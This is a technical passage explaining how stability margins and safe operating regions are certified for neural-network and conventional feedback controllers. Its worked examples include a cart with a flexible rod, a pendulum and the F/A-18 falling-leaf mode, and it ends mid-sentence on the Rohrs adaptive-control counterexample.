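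The plant is $\dot{x} = x + u$, which is unstable without control. The controller commands $\tilde{u} = -2x - w$, where $w = \tanh x$ is the neuron's output. The plant receives $u = \tilde{u} + p$, where the error $p$ is the output of an unknown block with input $q = \tilde{u} + p/2$. If the block multiplies $q$ by a constant $\delta$, this multiplies the command by the $f$ defined above. The proof only requires the total of $p^2$ over time to be at most $\alpha^2$ times the total of $q^2$, so the block can also be nonlinear or change over time.

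The proof uses only one property of the neuron, that its output $w = \tanh x$ always lies between 0 and its input $x$. Therefore $w(x - w) \ge 0$. Engineers call such an inequality a quadratic constraint because it contains only squares and products of signals.

Now take $\alpha = 2/3$, so that the total of $q^2 - \tfrac{9}{4}p^2$ is never negative. With $\dot{x} = -x - w + p$, multiplying everything out gives

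$$\frac{d}{dt}(3x^2) + \left(q^2 - \tfrac{9}{4}p^2\right) + 3w(x - w) = -2(x-p)^2 + w(x-p) - 2w^2$$

The right-hand side is never positive, because the product $w(x-p)$ is at most half of $w^2 + (x-p)^2$. On the left, the second and third terms add to at least zero over time. So $3x^2$ never exceeds its starting value. It is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that proves stability. For any disk smaller than 2/3, the same argument shows that $x$ returns to zero from every starting state.

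The certificate therefore guarantees stability for gains from half to double the normal value, and for phase changes of up to 37°. The true gain limits follow from the loop equation with the command multiplied by $k$, which is $\dot{x} = x - k(2x + \tanh x)$. The loop is also stable at every gain above 2, so the certified upper limit is far too low. But at gains below 0.5 the state diverges from distant starting points, so the certified lower limit is exact.

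### One matrix inequality for a whole network

Software can find numbers like 3 and 9/4 for a useful network, which nobody could do by hand. The first step is to separate the network into a linear system and a stack of activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions, such as tanh, that its neurons apply. The linear system carries the outputs of one layer to the inputs of the next. It can also have a state, which gives the network memory.

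Each activation obeys the same constraint as the neuron above. With the plant, network and unknown block combined, the whole proof becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top X + XA & XB \\ B^\top X & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} C & D \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} C & D \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0$$

The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ describe the linear part of the loop. The matrix $X$ must be positive definite and takes the place of the 3 in $3x^2$, so the Lyapunov function is $x^\top X x$. $M$ contains the constraints on the activations and the unknown block, each with an adjustable weight. The sign $\preceq 0$ means that the expression, like the right-hand side of the hand-worked proof, is not positive for any combination of signals.

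With the controller and $\alpha$ fixed, the unknowns appear only linearly, so standard semidefinite programming software can search for a solution. In the experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues, the network has 16 neurons and two memory states and the plant model has two states, so the matrix is 21 by 21 with 27 unknowns. The engineer narrows down the largest provable $\alpha$ by repeating the calculation with larger and smaller values.

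The networks have no bias terms, so a zero measurement produces a zero command and the controller does not shift the equilibrium. The form is otherwise quite general and includes ordinary feedforward and convolutional networks.

### Where the proof gives margin away

The symmetric disk margin is exact for a single-channel linear loop, but usually not for a loop with a neural-network controller, because the constraints that represent the neurons in the proof also allow much behavior that the actual network cannot produce.

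A constraint such as $w(v - w) \ge 0$, where $v$ is the input to the neuron, also allows $w$ to stay at zero, so the proof must hold with every neuron switched off. If a network passes, the linear controller that remains without the neurons would therefore pass by itself. In the one-neuron example, that controller is $-2x$, which is why the certified lower gain limit is 0.5.

This can rule out good networks. ReLU, a common activation function, passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such neurons can produce the command $-3\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, -x)$, which equals $-3x$ and stabilises the plant from any starting state. The certificate still fails because the constraints allow both neurons to output zero at once, which would leave the plant uncontrolled. The same rejection is justified for tanh networks, because their commands are bounded and can't bring an unstable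 plant back from arbitrarily far away.

The constraints also allow a neuron's response to vary erratically over time, although a real activation function is fixed. Junnarkar and colleagues note that adding filters to the constraints can restrict the unknown block to linear dynamics that do not change with time, but they chose simpler constraints to keep the computation manageable. Restricting the search to quadratic Lyapunov functions can further reduce the certified margin.

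Bounding a known nonlinearity in the plant has a similar drawback. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) avoid this by analysing the known equations directly. They certify regions up to 78 times larger than a matrix-inequality method does.

If the software finds no solution, the loop may still be stable, so a failed proof provides no upper bound on the margin.

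### Training a network that passes

A network trained only for reward has no particular reason to satisfy the inequality. The method of Junnarkar and colleagues alternates between improving the reward and restoring the certificate:

1. A reinforcement-learning step changes the network's parameters to increase its reward.
2. Software checks whether the changed network still has a certificate for the required disk. If so, training continues from there.
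3. If not, the method replaces the network with a nearby one that does.

Finding that nearby network is harder than checking a fixed one, because the controller's parameters and the matrix $X$ are both unknown and the inequality multiplies them. A change of variables removes most of these products. In the new variables, the software can choose the controller, $X$ and the weights on the neurons at the same time, with only the weight on the unknown block held fixed. The method then keeps that $X$ and those weights, returns to the original variables, and searches for the closest controller that they certify.

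The test task was a 1-kilogram cart carrying an upright flexible rod, 1 metre long, with a 0.1-kilogram mass at its tip. The controller measured the position of the tip and pushed the cart with up to 20 newtons. Junnarkar and colleagues required $\alpha = 0.353$, which guarantees about 3 decibels of gain and 20° of phase. They trained each controller three times in simulation, with these average rewards:

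| Controller | Certified disk margin | Approximate reward (maximum 4000) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | None | 3000 |
| Network with memory | None | 3000 |
| Network with memory, alternating method | 0.353 | 2250 |
| Linear controller, alternating method | 0.353 | 1500 |

The certified network earned about 50 percent more reward than the linear controller with the same guarantee, and about a quarter less than the networks with no guarantee. Junnarkar and colleagues interpret this as the usual trade-off between performance and robustness.

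The way reward is calculated makes that interpretation less certain. In each of 2,000 time steps, the controller earns up to 1 point for keeping the cart and rod still near the centre and up to 1 point for using little force. A controller that never pushed the cart would score at least 2,000, more than the certified linear controller. But it could not be certified, because it would let a drifting cart roll away. Some of the gap in reward may reflect how much force a certified controller has to use. The episodes also lasted only 2 seconds, too short to reveal slow instabilities. The paper does not report how much extra gain or delay the uncertified networks tolerate, so the experiment measures the reward lost to certification but not the robustness added.

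Later papers use related training methods. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) first trains the network with a penalty for violating a Lyapunov condition at sampled states, then starts the projections. It extends this approach from state estimators to controllers. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) instead checks the network after training. If the check fails, training can resume with a penalty based on the size of the violation. The guarantee does not depend on the training method, because the proof concerns only the final parameters.

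### Does the certificate cover the flexible rod?

In the cart experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues trained and evaluated the controllers on a simulation of the flexible rod, but proved the margins for a simpler model in which the rod is rigid and the whole assembly moves as one mass. They did this to demonstrate designing with a simple model. If the difference between the two models fits inside the disk of size 0.353, the certificate also covers the flexible rod.

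Junnarkar and colleagues do not report this check, but their published equations are enough for an independent calculation. Dividing the flexible plant's transfer function by the rigid one's gives

$$f(s) = \frac{k + 0.9s - 0.0133s^2}{k + 0.9s + 0.1052s^2}$$

where $k$ is the bending stiffness of the rod. A disk containing this $f$ must have a size of at least $2|f-1|/|f+1|$. At low frequencies $f$ is close to 1, because the rod hardly bends. At very high frequencies, only the $s^2$ terms matter and $f$ tends to $-0.0133/0.1052$, or about −0.13. The tip then moves in the opposite direction to the rigid model's prediction. Covering it would take a disk of size $2 \times 1.13/0.87$, or about 2.6, more than seven times the certified size.

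Two details in the paper need interpretation. It does not define one of the masses, which the formula takes as 0.1 kilograms, but setting it to zero only changes the limit from −0.127 to −0.128. It also gives the stiffness of steel as 200·10⁻⁹ gigapascals, where the usual value is about 200. The high-frequency limit is the same either way, but the frequency at which the rod leaves the disk is not. With ordinary steel, the figures are:

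| Frequency | Ratio $f$ | Disk size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rad/s | 1.002 | 0.002 |
| 100 rad/s | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 128 rad/s | 1.43 | 0.35 |
| 244 rad/s (resonance) | magnitude 32, about 90° late | 2.0 |
| 370 rad/s | about −1 | 49 |
| Very high | −0.13 | 2.6 |

The rigid model describes the rod well up to about 128 radians per second, or 20 cycles per second. With the printed stiffness, the rod would be almost limp and would leave the disk at about 2.7 radians per second.

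Requiring a somewhat larger margin would not fix this. In any loop whose gain vanishes at high frequency, $2|1+L|/|1-L|$ tends to 2, so the symmetric disk margin can't exceed 2, and no controller for this cart could reach 2.6. The certified networks have the same limit because each contains a linear controller that passes the same test.

The flexible rod may still be stable under the certified network. A controller that hardly responds at 244 radians per second may never excite the resonance, and the rewards suggest that the network behaved reasonably well on the flexible rod. But those rewards are empirical evidence, like a passed simulation trial, and the guarantee was proved only for the rigid model.

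A more suitable uncertainty set would be small at low frequencies, where the rigid model is accurate, and large at high frequencies, where the loop gain is low. Filters in the constraints can describe such a set. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024), by the same three researchers, uses this approach to bound the error of a rigid model so that the set includes the flexible rod. Engineers can also model the bending directly, with an uncertain frequency and damping, as NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) does for lightly damped systems.

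The certificate also leaves out the simulation's limit on the cart's force. If the network commands 40 newtons and the motor delivers 20, the effective gain is 0.5, below the certified minimum of 0.70. The disk covers this limit only while commands stay below about 29 newtons and nothing else in the loop changes.

### Delay, and a case where the true margin is known

The 20° of phase in the certificate cannot be converted into a delay in seconds, because a neural network has no single crossover frequency to divide it by. A delay's phase lag also grows without limit as frequency rises. At frequencies above 35 radians per second, even a 10-millisecond delay adds more than 20° of lag, which puts it outside the disk of size 0.353. Certifying a delay margin therefore requires an uncertainty set built for delays.

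*An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2019) built such sets for linear controllers. Its results also show how far a proven margin can fall below the true one, which can be calculated for a linear loop. For an unstable plant, the paper required the loop to tolerate any gain increase up to a factor of 1.5 together with any phase change up to 15°, and designed the controller to tolerate as much additional delay as possible.

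Ringh and colleagues' method guaranteed a delay margin of 1.870 in the model's time units, 17 percent below the 2.254 calculated directly for the finished loop. They think the most likely cause of the gap is the simple function they used to approximate the exact limit on the delay.

With the gain and phase held at their normal values, the same loop tolerated a delay of 4.015, more than twice the guaranteed 1.870. Most of this difference arises because the guarantee also covers changes in gain and phase, which lower the tolerated delay to 2.254. Only the remaining drop, from 2.254 to 1.870, is due to conservatism in the proof. For a neural network the true margin is usually unknown, so the two effects are hard to separate.

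### Margins near an equilibrium

An engineer can avoid most of this conservatism by asking a narrower question, namely how much gain, phase or delay the loop tolerates for very small movements around one equilibrium. Close to that point, a smooth network behaves like a linear controller, with its slopes as the gains. The linearised closed loop has the matrix

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_k}\,\frac{\partial N_k}{\partial x_j}$$

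where $f_i$ is now the rate of change of state $i$, $u_k$ is command $k$ and $N_k$ is the network output that sets it. The loop is stable near the equilibrium if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts. The classical formulas then give the margins.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, applied this approach to a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. They trained networks to imitate the power-optimal controller that brings it to a hover, and studied how a network's size and shape affected the hover's stability and how much delay it tolerated. They used smooth activation functions because ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

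The optimal controller has no such margins because its command jumps when the quadcopter reaches the target, so it has no slope there. The network smooths out this jump. The optimal trajectories also reach the target with different commands, which makes the training data inconsistent at that point. Izzo and colleagues replaced those commands with the one that holds the quadcopter in a hover. They also point out that repeated training runs can produce different parameters, so a linearised margin applies to one trained network rather than to the design.

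A linearised margin may not hold far from the equilibrium, as the one-neuron loop shows. The controller $-2x - \tanh x$ has a slope of −3 at $x = 0$, so by linear analysis the gain can fall to a third of its normal value. At 0.4 times the normal gain, the state returns to zero from small starting values but diverges from any starting value beyond about 1.92, because tanh flattens out and adds too little to the command. The global certificate has a lower limit of 0.5, so it correctly excludes this gain.

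A steady push can also move the equilibrium to a point where the network has a different slope, as the current did with the underwater vehicle. Talukder and Kumar (2021) address such shifts in *Robust Stability of Neural-Network Controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, giving a change in a quadcopter's payload and a fault in a power network as possible causes. They point out that earlier methods based on quadratic constraints assume a known, fixed equilibrium. Their method limits how steeply the network's output can change and proves stability for a whole range of plant parameters, each with its own equilibrium. The guarantee is local, so the method also provides a set of starting states from which the loop returns to equilibrium for every plant in the range.

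## Certified regions of safe operation, compared with searches on the same loop

A margin proved near an equilibrium is useful only if the engineer knows how near the state has to be. The region of attraction defines that limit, and engineers can use a proof to bound it from inside and a simulated failure to bound it from outside.

### How a Lyapunov function certifies a region

Suppose that a controller and its plant together follow

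$$\dot{x} = -x + 2x^2y, \qquad \dot{y} = -y$$

A natural candidate for a Lyapunov function is $V = x^2 + y^2$, the squared distance from the equilibrium at the origin. Along any trajectory it changes at the rate

$$\dot{V} = -2x^2 - 2y^2 + 4x^3y$$

The certificate takes three steps:

1. Choose a level $c$ and take all the states with $V \le c$. Here they form a disc of radius $\sqrt{c}$.
2. Prove that $V$ decreases everywhere in the disc except at the origin. A trajectory that starts in the disc then cannot leave it, because $V$ would have to rise above $c$, and it must end at the origin.
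3. Enlarge $c$ and repeat until the proof fails.

In this loop, the proof works for every $c$ below 1.54, which certifies a disc of radius 1.24.

The true region is also known here. The product $xy$ changes at the rate $-2xy(1-xy)$, so a state returns to the origin exactly when $xy$ is less than 1. This region is unbounded in some directions, and the largest disc centred on the origin that fits inside it has a radius of 1.41. A simulation started at $x = y = 1.05$, which is 1.48 from the origin, diverges. The proof and that one failure alone would place the radius of the largest safe disc between 1.24 and 1.48.

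The proof stops at a radius of 1.24 because the discs are the wrong shape, although the loop still works there. At $x = 1.13$ and $y = 0.65$, which is 1.30 from the origin, $V$ rises at first, so no disc containing this state can pass step 2, even though the state returns to the origin. A Lyapunov function with level sets closer to the shape of the true region would certify more of it.

### Branch and bound

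Step 2 is the difficult one because it concerns infinitely many states. Branch-and-bound software handles it by computing a guaranteed lower bound on an expression over a box of states. If the bound is positive, the expression is positive throughout the box. If not, the software splits the box and repeats the calculation on each piece.

The plant $\dot{x} = x + u$ with the controller $u = -2\tanh x$ is small enough to do by hand. With $V = x^2$ and $x$ positive, $V$ decreases wherever $2\tanh x - x$ is positive. On an interval from $a$ to $b$, $\tanh x$ is at least $\tanh a$ and $x$ is at most $b$, so the expression is at least $2\tanh a - b$. For the interval from 0.5 to 1.7, this gives:

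| Interval | Guaranteed lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.7 | −0.78 | Split |
| 0.5 to 1.1 | −0.18 | Split |
| 1.1 to 1.7 | −0.10 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.12 | Proved |
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.23 | Proved |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.20 | Proved |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 0.07 | Proved |

The four short intervals cover every number between 0.5 and 1.7, so the proof is complete. The expression never falls below 0.17 on this range. The first bound was negative only because it combined the smallest $\tanh x$ with the largest $x$, which never occur together.

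The method works poorly where the expression approaches zero. In this loop that happens at the equilibrium and at $x = 1.915$, the edge of the true region. No interval that starts at $x = 0$ can pass, however short, so the software has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which a linearised analysis can often cover.

Certifying neural networks requires tighter bounds than these. The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron's output with straight lines instead of constants, carries those lines through the network and processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics card. Yang, Dai and colleagues applied it to this problem in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). Earlier researchers had mostly used SMT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. Those solvers could handle only simple controllers, and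 most of their guarantees assumed that the controller measures the full state. Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that use partial measurements.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended the earlier verifier to continuous-time models, where the condition contains the gradient of $V$ as well as $V$. They report that it produces proofs 40 to 10,000 times faster than the SMT solver dReal. The comparison covers only the systems they could formally verify, which suggests that some of their trained controllers have no complete proof.

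### Training the controller and its certificate together

A controller may stabilise a large region while a badly shaped $V$ certifies only a small part of it. Many researchers therefore make $V$ a neural network too and train it alongside the controller.

Li and colleagues base their training on a theorem by Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies some region inside the true one. A Zubov function $W$ satisfies a stricter equation,

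$$\nabla W(x)^\top f(x) = -\Psi(x)\,(1 - W(x))$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state and $\Psi$ is positive away from the equilibrium. $W$ is zero at the equilibrium and reaches 1 exactly at the boundary of the region of attraction. For the loop $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$, the function $W = x^2$ satisfies the equation with $\Psi = 2x^2$. It reaches 1 at $x = \pm 1$, and those are the points beyond which the state diverges.

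A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so it is not a proof by itself, but it does show roughly where the boundary is, which helps in choosing training states. On the cart-pole, a system with four state variables in which a cart balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1 percent of the box that Li and colleagues trained on, so nearly all random samples would have fallen outside it. They instead used gradient steps to pick one batch of states inside the current estimate and another outside. They also started with a small box and enlarged it to include the farthest states that converging trajectories passed through.

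The second stage removes the remaining errors. A gradient search looks for states inside the estimated region where $V$ fails to decrease, and training adjusts both networks until the search finds none. The verifier then attempts the proof. Without the first stage, training failed because counterexamples accumulated faster than it could eliminate them.

Li and colleagues certify regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume that earlier methods achieved. Volume ratios can make gains in width look larger than they are, because doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 4 with two state variables and by 64 with six. The earlier methods also produced different controllers, so the larger volumes could come from better controllers, better proofs, or both.

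### One pendulum, certified four ways

Junnarkar and colleagues did separate the two in their April 2026 paper, using a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kilograms and is half a metre long. The motor delivers at most 0.75 newton metres, 2 percent more than the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller is a network with eight neurons and two memory states, so the closed loop has four state variables.

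They certified the pendulum against two requirements. In the first, an outside torque of up to 10 percent of the motor's limit disturbs the pendulum. A Lyapunov function cannot decrease at every step under a disturbance, so its place goes to a storage function, which may rise by a limited amount:

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le \gamma^2 |d_k|^2 - |e_k|^2$$

Here $d_k$ is the disturbance at time step $k$, $e_k$ contains the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and $\gamma$ is 100. Summing over the time steps shows that the total of $|e_k|^2$ is at most $\gamma^2$ times the total of $|d_k|^2$, plus the starting value of $V$. The proof must also show that no permitted disturbance can push the state out of the region.

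The second requirement is that $V$ never rises, even though the motor's torque can differ from the command by up to 25 percent at any instant. There is no outside torque in this case.

The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity (radians times radians per second), with the total computing time for training and proof:

| Method | Area with disturbance | Time | Area with 25% input error | Time |
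|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality, initial controller | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Branch and bound, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Branch and bound, storage function trained | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Branch and bound, both trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The first two rows use the same loop and storage function, so the 51-fold increase under disturbance comes entirely from the method of proof. The matrix inequality represents the sine in the gravity term and the motor's torque limit only through quadratic constraints, while branch and bound uses the actual equations. Training both networks then adds 52 percent. Training the storage function alone adds 32 percent, so most of that gain comes from reshaping it.

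The proof for the fully trained loop is much slower to compute, taking 26 minutes under disturbance and 96 minutes with input error, while the matrix inequality takes about two seconds. Training takes only 6 and 19 minutes, respectively.

The areas are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, the plotted region is a projection that includes every pendulum state the certificate covers for at least one setting of the controller's memory. A controller starts with its memory at zero, and the region certified for that setting may be smaller. Second, the disturbance requirement is loose. With $\gamma = 100$, a constant torque of 0.075 newton metres could cause a deviation of 7.5 radians, more than a full turn, without violating the inequality. For a disturbance of that size, the useful part of the guarantee is that the state stays in the region.

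### What the gradient search could and could not bound

Junnarkar and colleagues look for the largest provable region by bisection, trying one level of the storage function and then a higher or lower one. At each level, a gradient search first looks for a state and disturbance that violate the certificate's condition. The verifier runs only if the search finds no violation, because a single violation rules out a proof at that level.

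For the fully trained loop under disturbance, the verifier certified an area of 12.5, and the search found no violations in an area of 13.1. Before training, both areas were 8.2. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to the verifier's looser bounds on the more complicated trained storage function. Violations that the search missed could also explain some of it. Either way, a better verifier could add at most about 5 percent to the certified area with this storage function.

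The value 12.5 is a lower bound on the pendulum's true safe region, but 13.1 is not an upper bound. The search tested only the certificate's condition, which a state can violate without the pendulum falling. In the first example, $V$ rises at $x = 1.13$ and $y = 0.65$, but the loop still recovers. A different storage function might certify 20 for the same controller.

To find an upper bound, an engineer would have to simulate the pendulum from many states outside the certified region, with disturbances chosen to do the most harm, and record the mildest starting state from which it does not recover. If failures turned up just outside the certified region, the certificate would already cover nearly everything that could be certified. If they turned up only much farther out, it would be worth looking for a better storage function. Junnarkar and colleagues simulated trajectories to decide how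 far to expand the training region, but they report no upper bound from failures.

For the second requirement, the published data give one outer limit without simulation. A motor weakened by 25 percent delivers at most 0.56 newton metres, and gravity's torque exceeds that at tilts beyond about 50°, so a pendulum that starts at rest beyond that angle falls whatever the controller. This limit bounds the region in only one direction, but it applies to the pendulum itself and not just to the storage function.

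### Gain errors, but no delay

The 25 percent input error looks like an allowance for a badly modelled motor, and partly it is. If $\tilde{u}$ is the commanded torque after the torque limit and $w$ is the error that the plant adds to it, the uncertainty set contains everything that satisfies

$$|w(t)| \le 0.25\,|\tilde{u}(t)|$$

at every instant. This includes any gain between 0.75 and 1.25, or about −2.5 to +1.9 decibels, and the gain may vary over time or with the size of the command.

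The set excludes any delay, however short. Suppose the command is a sine wave of 0.5 newton metres at 5 radians per second and reaches the motor 10 milliseconds late, which is one time step in this simulation. When the command passes through zero, the motor is still delivering 0.025 newton metres, but the inequality allows no error at that instant. Actuator lag and a bending shaft also break the inequality, because they make the torque depend on earlier commands. A dead zone, where the motor ignores very small commands, is outside the set too, because the error there equals the whole command.

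Over a full cycle, the error from that 10-millisecond delay averages only 5 percent of the command. The disk margins in the previous section limit the total error over time instead of its value at each instant, so they can cover small errors like this one. Junnarkar and colleagues describe their set as sufficient for analysing gain margins and name constraints over time as future work. The certified area of 8.1 therefore holds for a motor with the wrong strength but not for one that responds late, although most real motors have both faults.

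### The F/A-18 falling leaf, bounded from both sides

The most complete comparison of proof and search concerns a conventional controller, the one on the F/A-18 Hornet fighter. From the early 1980s, these aircraft sometimes went out of control in a motion called the falling leaf, rolling and yawing together in large swings, and several were lost. The US Navy's air systems command and Boeing revised the controller in 2001, mainly by feeding back the sideslip angle and its rate of change, and the revised version suppressed the motion in flight tests.

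Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas asked whether standard analysis would have distinguished the two controllers. They linearised the aircraft at eight flight conditions and calculated margins for the worst one, a banked turn with 10° of sideslip. The rudder loop had a gain margin of 20.8 decibels and a phase margin of 68.7° with the original controller, compared with 20.5 decibels and 69.5° with the revised one. For the stabilator, the movable tail surface that controls pitch, both controllers had a phase margin of 66.8° and a delay margin of 0.089 seconds. In the aileron loop, the original controller had the larger gain margin, at 43.4 decibels against 38.3.

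A more advanced linear test did distinguish the two controllers. It allowed an error in one control surface's command to affect the others, as happens when roll and yaw interact. This is the kind of coupling that drives the falling leaf. In turns with sideslip, the original controller tolerated relative errors of up to 0.33 and the revised one up to 0.49. Without the coupling, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.55.

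The falling leaf is nonlinear, so in a second paper, *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, the same researchers bounded the region of attraction. They measured the size of an upset by a single number,

$$\beta = \left(\frac{\text{sideslip}}{10°}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{angle of attack}}{25°}\right)^2 + \cdots$$

with similar terms for the three rotation rates, the bank angle and the controller's internal state, all measured from their values in a steady 35° banked turn. An upset of 10° in sideslip alone has $\beta = 1$. The question is how large $\beta$ can be before some upset of that size defeats the controller.

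The inner bound came from a search for a polynomial Lyapunov function, using polynomials of degree three to approximate the closed loop. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, software can write it as a sum of squares, which reduces the problem to a matrix inequality. The search alternated between improving the Lyapunov function and improving the certified region. The outer bound came from simulating random upsets on the surface of a large ellipsoid. Whenever one diverged, the procedure shrank the ellipsoid slightly and continued, for a total of 2 million simulations per controller.

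| Evidence about the largest safe $\beta$ | Original controller | Revised controller |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, Lyapunov function of the linearised loop | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Certified, improved quadratic function | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Certified, fourth-degree function | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Failure found by simulation | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The carelessly chosen certificate in the first row covers less than 1° of pure sideslip for either controller, while the fourth-degree function covers about 14° for the original controller and 21° for the revised one. Because $\beta$ is a squared quantity, the gap in width between the certified region and the failures found by search (the last two rows) is only 7 percent for the original controller and 17 percent for the revised one.

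The bounds are close enough to show that, for these models, the revised controller tolerates larger upsets than the original. The original fails at 2.298, while the revised one provably recovers from every upset up to 4.299, so no further searching or better proof could reverse the order. Two lower bounds alone could not have established this, because the original controller might only have been harder to certify, nor could two upper bounds, because the search might have missed a milder failure of the revised controller.

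The polynomial models are the weaker part of the argument. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted them to angles of attack within 25° of the turn's value, roughly −5° to 45°, but the certified regions extend from −15° to 55° for the original controller and from −32° to 72° for the revised one. The models also omit the actuators' limits and lags. In a fuller simulation that includes both, the aircraft recovered from every upset the researchers sampled from the certified regions.

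They also searched the fuller simulation for failures, with 10,000 runs per controller. The original controller failed at a $\beta$ of 2.154, lower than in the polynomial model and close to the certified 2.006. For the revised controller, the random search found no failures below 12.00. But when they took the upset that had made the polynomial model fail and enlarged it by 10 percent, the fuller simulation failed at 7.132. The random search had greatly overestimated the safe range because 10,000 runs are few for a search over seven variables.

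The original validation had also included many simulations. *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) cites the falling leaf as an example of a nonlinear effect that random simulation can miss. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a nonlinear simulation can reproduce the motion, so the aircraft model was not the problem. Their search for failures would have ranked the controllers correctly without any proof. However, they knew from the flight tests which controller was better, and they chose a flight condition where the falling leaf was likely. Their study is good evidence that two-sided bounds can reveal a difference that classical margins do not show, but it does not show that engineers would have found the problem beforehand.

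### A check on hardware

If simulated failures and proofs rely on the same model, an error in that model can make both wrong about the physical machine in the same way. *Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) describes a hardware test of a learned controller. The researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning on a detailed simulation of a nonlinear system, then approximated the trained network with a polynomial of first- and second-degree terms. They applied Lyapunov analysis to the approximation to derive limits on the machine's physical parameters within which the loop should stay stable. They then ran the network on the real machine without retraining it, over a wide range of states and parameters, and report that the results confirmed the analysis.

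The Lyapunov analysis applies to the polynomial, not to the network. Unless someone also bounds the difference between them, the predicted limits are estimates and not certified margins. The experiments support those estimates for one machine. Runs just inside and just outside a predicted limit are the most informative, because runs deep inside it would succeed even if the limit were badly wrong.

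### How many state variables a proof can handle

As of 2026, the systems with complete proofs are small. The pendulum that Junnarkar and colleagues certified has four state variables, including the controller's memory, and the verifier also had to cover every value of the disturbance or input error. The F/A-18 analysis had seven state variables, and finding each fourth-degree Lyapunov function took seven to eight hours on a 2011 desktop. Chakraborty and colleagues put the practical limit of their method at about seven to ten state variables, with polynomials of degree three to five. By comparison, a legged robot with 12 joints has 36 state variables, counting the position and velocity of each joint and the body.

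Both methods of proof need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Cutting each axis into four pieces, as in the hand-worked example, gives 256 boxes with four state variables, about 16,000 with seven and more than $10^{21}$ with 36. Branch-and-bound software needs far fewer boxes because it splits only where it has to, but the number still grows steeply. For a sum-of-squares proof with cubic dynamics and a fourth-degree Lyapunov function, the main matrix has about 120 rows with seven state variables and over 9,000 with 36.

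A controller with only partial measurements has to estimate the state, so the proof must also cover the estimation error. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) combines the true state and the error into one state, which doubles the number of variables. A pendulum then has four variables instead of two, not counting any disturbance.

Matrix inequalities for the whole network scale better than branch and bound, as the two-second proofs for the pendulum suggest, but on the pendulum they certified only 2 percent of the area that branch and bound did for the same loop under disturbance. Simulated searches have no comparable limit on size, and Shi and colleagues used one to make a full quadruped fall. For a robot of that size, an engineer can easily get upper bounds on the margin but usually no useful lower bound.

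Researchers can get around the limit by simplifying the model before attempting the proof. Chakraborty and colleagues dropped the aircraft's speed, pitch angle and heading, leaving six of the nine state variables, then added one for the controller. They also left out the actuator dynamics to save computing time. These omissions turned known parts of the aircraft into unmodelled dynamics. The certificate had no uncertainty set to cover them, so only the fuller simulation could show whether they mattered.

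## How tests and certificates handle dynamics missing from the model

The F/A-18 certificate left out the aircraft's actuators, and the cart certificate left out the bending of the cart's rod. The effect of each omission could be checked because a fuller model existed, but a real machine doesn't come with one.

A model can have equations of the right form but the wrong numbers in them, such as a mass that is 10 percent too low. It can lack some behaviour altogether, such as delay, actuator lag or bending. It can also be right on the day of the test and wrong a year later because of wear, a heavier payload or new software. Tests and certificates cover these errors very differently:

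| Error | Hardware test | Simulation test | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | Covers the tested machine's true values, even if nobody knows them | Covers the values the engineer simulates | Covers every value in the uncertainty set, in any combination |
| Missing dynamics | Covers whatever the test excites | Covers only what somebody coded | Covers only dynamics that fit inside the set |
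| Later changes | Needs a new test | Covers changes the engineer simulated in advance | Still holds if the plant stays in the set and the controller is the same |

A certificate can cover an unlimited range of parameters without covering any dynamics missing from the model. That combination led to a long argument among control theorists in the 1980s.

### The Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers keep a loop stable when the plant's parameters are unknown. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated these controllers on a plant with a little extra lag in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

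The nominal model is $2/(s+1)$, and the controller should make it behave like a faster reference model, $3/(s+3)$. The controller commands $u = k_r r + k_y y$, where $r$ is the reference and $y$ the measured output. It changes both gains according to the error $e$, the difference between $y$ and the output of the reference model:

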